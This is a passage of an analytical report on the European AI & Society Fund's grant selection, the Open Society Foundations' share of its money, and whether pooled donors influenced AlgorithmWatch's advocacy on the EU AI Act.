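For the European AI Fund's first open call, its director and a donor representative screened 220 applications. A selection committee of donors then invited 32 organisations to submit full proposals. Five outside experts commented on the proposals but did not attend the selection meeting, which the fund later considered a mistake. Sixteen organisations received grants. For the pandemic grant, the director invited selected organisations to apply instead of holding an open call, and donor representatives chose among them.

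OSF therefore had the right to take part in choosing AlgorithmWatch. It is unclear whether it did, because the fund named the outside experts but not the donors' representatives. When the fund awarded its first grants, the co-chairs of the steering committee came from Mozilla and Luminate. Becky Hogge, who had handled AlgorithmWatch's application to OSF for the 2019 report, later became a co-chair and stepped down in May 2022. Another OSF employee, Guillermo Beltrà, was co-chair in 2023, alongside Carla Hustedt of Stiftung Mercator.

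The fund's annual reports describe a common budget and mention neither donors reserving their money for particular grantees nor a rule against it. The steering committee controls the budget, which makes earmarking for a single organisation unlikely but does not rule out a private agreement.

### How much of the money was OSF's

OSF was the fund's largest contributor in both years for which it published amounts by donor.

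| Year | OSF | All new contributions | OSF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €594,884 | €2,634,942 | 22.6% |
| 2023 (budgeted) | €415,372 | €1,850,198 | 22.5% |

OSF had supported the fund since its early phase, but the first annual report gives no amounts for individual donors. The figure for OSF's 2023 share may be slightly too high, because the European AI & Society Fund put that year's contributions at over €2 million elsewhere in the same report. If OSF paid the budgeted amount, its share would be under 21 per cent.

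A notional OSF share of AlgorithmWatch's grant can be worked out by multiplying the grant by OSF's share of the pool. Over the two years together, OSF provided €1,010,256 of €4,485,140, or 22.5 per cent:

€293,338 × 22.5% ≈ €66,000

This assumes that OSF's share was the same in 2021 and early 2024. If it was between 10 and 40 per cent in those months, and AlgorithmWatch spent the grant evenly, the result would be about €52,000 to €86,000. The central figure comes to around €20,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of AlgorithmWatch's income in 2022.

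The result is an accounting device, since nobody can trace particular euros through the pool. The fund entered 2023 with €2.17 million left over from earlier years, more than its budgeted new income for that year. The figure also does not measure what OSF's participation changed. Without OSF, the fund might have given AlgorithmWatch the same grant and turned down a weaker applicant, or it might have had no money for AlgorithmWatch at all. Providing 22.5 per cent of the money also did not give OSF the same share of control. It could have had less, as one of thirteen members of a committee, or more, when its employee was co-chair.

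AlgorithmWatch's accounts, its lobby register entries and the list of commitments at the end of 2024 show no direct OSF grant for work on the AI Act. A smaller grant that had ended by then could be missing from all three.

### The objection that funders shape policy

Critics of OSF have long argued that it uses the groups it funds to steer politics. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made this accusation over migration and in 2018 passed a package of laws it called "Stop Soros". Patrick Gaspard, then OSF's president, replied that the government had misrepresented the foundation's work for political gain. Although that dispute was not about AI, the underlying objection applies to any foundation that pays for advocacy, because the foundation can promote policies without standing for election or arguing for them under its own name.

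The pooled fund openly sought to affect policy. One of its measures of success for 2023 to 2025 was whether lawmakers adopted its grantees' recommendations. Beltrà said that without civil society, European technology rules "would have taken a radically different form". In April 2023, shortly before the Parliament voted on its position, the fund collected written reports from its first grantees. European AI & Society Fund (2023) summarises these reports and policy outcomes on the Act.

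The fund said it "does not advocate", but in April 2021 its director spoke at a workshop in the European Parliament, where she highlighted reports by AlgorithmWatch and two other grantees and presented the fund's own analysis of gaps in the proposed law. The fund later gave the Centre for Democracy and Technology extra money to help civil society groups reach the Council, which led to a meeting with member states.

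None of this shows that OSF or the fund told AlgorithmWatch what to demand. AlgorithmWatch declares in the lobby register that it lobbies only in its own interest and has no clients. This declaration addresses only whether someone commissioned the lobbying. An organisation can act in its own interest and still avoid positions that might lose it a grant. The European AI & Society Fund acknowledges "inherent power imbalances" between funders and grantees.

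AlgorithmWatch's range of funders is a better argument against the claim that OSF controlled it, because the organisation could have lost the notional OSF share without serious damage to its budget. However, the funders are less separate than they appear, because Stiftung Mercator, Luminate and the Robert Bosch Stiftung all funded AlgorithmWatch directly and also contributed to the pooled fund.

The 2023 statement has 150 signatures. A few organisations appear twice, but support was clearly broad. About two dozen of the names also appear on the fund's lists of grantees. Grants were more common among the drafters. Eight of the thirteen, including AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now, had grants from the fund at the time. Amnesty International, which co-signed the letter to the ministers, was not on the fund's list. Some signatories, such as epicenter.works in Austria, also received money directly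 from OSF. The signatures show that the demands were common among digital rights and human rights groups, but not that these groups reached them independently of shared funders.

The order of events is stronger evidence that the fund did not dictate AlgorithmWatch's demands. AlgorithmWatch had called for public registers and a ban on face recognition that could amount to mass surveillance in October 2020, six months before its policy grant began, so the donors could already read its views when they chose it.

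That choice is still a form of influence. The donors funded 16 of 220 applicants in the first call, and the fund later found that the field depended heavily on a small number of funders. A rejected applicant might have had similar views but no money to employ someone in Brussels for three years. OSF and the other donors could therefore affect which civil society groups had the staff to follow the negotiations, even if they never discussed the text of the law with them.
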